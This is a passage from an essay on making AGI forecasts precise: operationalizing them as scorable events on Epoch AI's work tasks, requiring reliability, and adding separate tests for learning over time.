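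The forecasts that people can score also aren't a representative sample. Developers can train a model on tasks with a clear scoring rule, so progress on those tasks is likely to be faster than elsewhere. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models on Epoch AI's own work, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, although models of that generation had nearly perfect scores on many benchmarks. Todd's results are therefore a good reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks than most people did, but a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner by the same amount.

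### A forecast that survives a dispute over definitions

Two people who disagree about what AGI means can still bet on the same event, provided that the forecast describes the event without using the word. "AGI by 2029" could become:

> There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2029, one publicly available system, with its standard tools and no human help, will complete at least 90% of a new set of Epoch AI's work tasks to the standard Epoch AI's staff expect of each other, for less than the staff would cost.

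The 60% is only an example. The wording specifies the system and its tools, uses tasks that don't exist yet, and names people who can judge the results. It requires reliability because an average score might hide complete failure on some tasks. It concerns what a system can do, so whether Epoch AI actually replaces anyone needs a separate forecast.

Vague words can reappear. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their plans if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Someone would have to decide what "substantially" means and whether to measure half by hours, cost or number of tasks. Their other example is a system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. Testing for that would require only a list of projects and a minimum success rate.

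A single test can also turn out to be flawed, or its tasks can leak. A varied list of tasks, like the one that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on, reduces these risks. Forecasters can add a rule for replacing a test that stops working, and choose who will apply it before anyone knows which side it would help. They can also give probabilities for several years, because someone whose median is 2030 may think 2027 is quite likely or almost impossible.

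Someone who thinks general intelligence requires more than success at Epoch AI's tasks can add a forecast for whatever is missing. If they care about lasting learning, for example, they could estimate the chance that the same system will do the job noticeably better after six months of experience, without its developer retraining it. The system might succeed at Epoch AI's tasks in 2028 but fail this learning test, and two forecasters could agree on those results while still disagreeing about whether to call it AGI.
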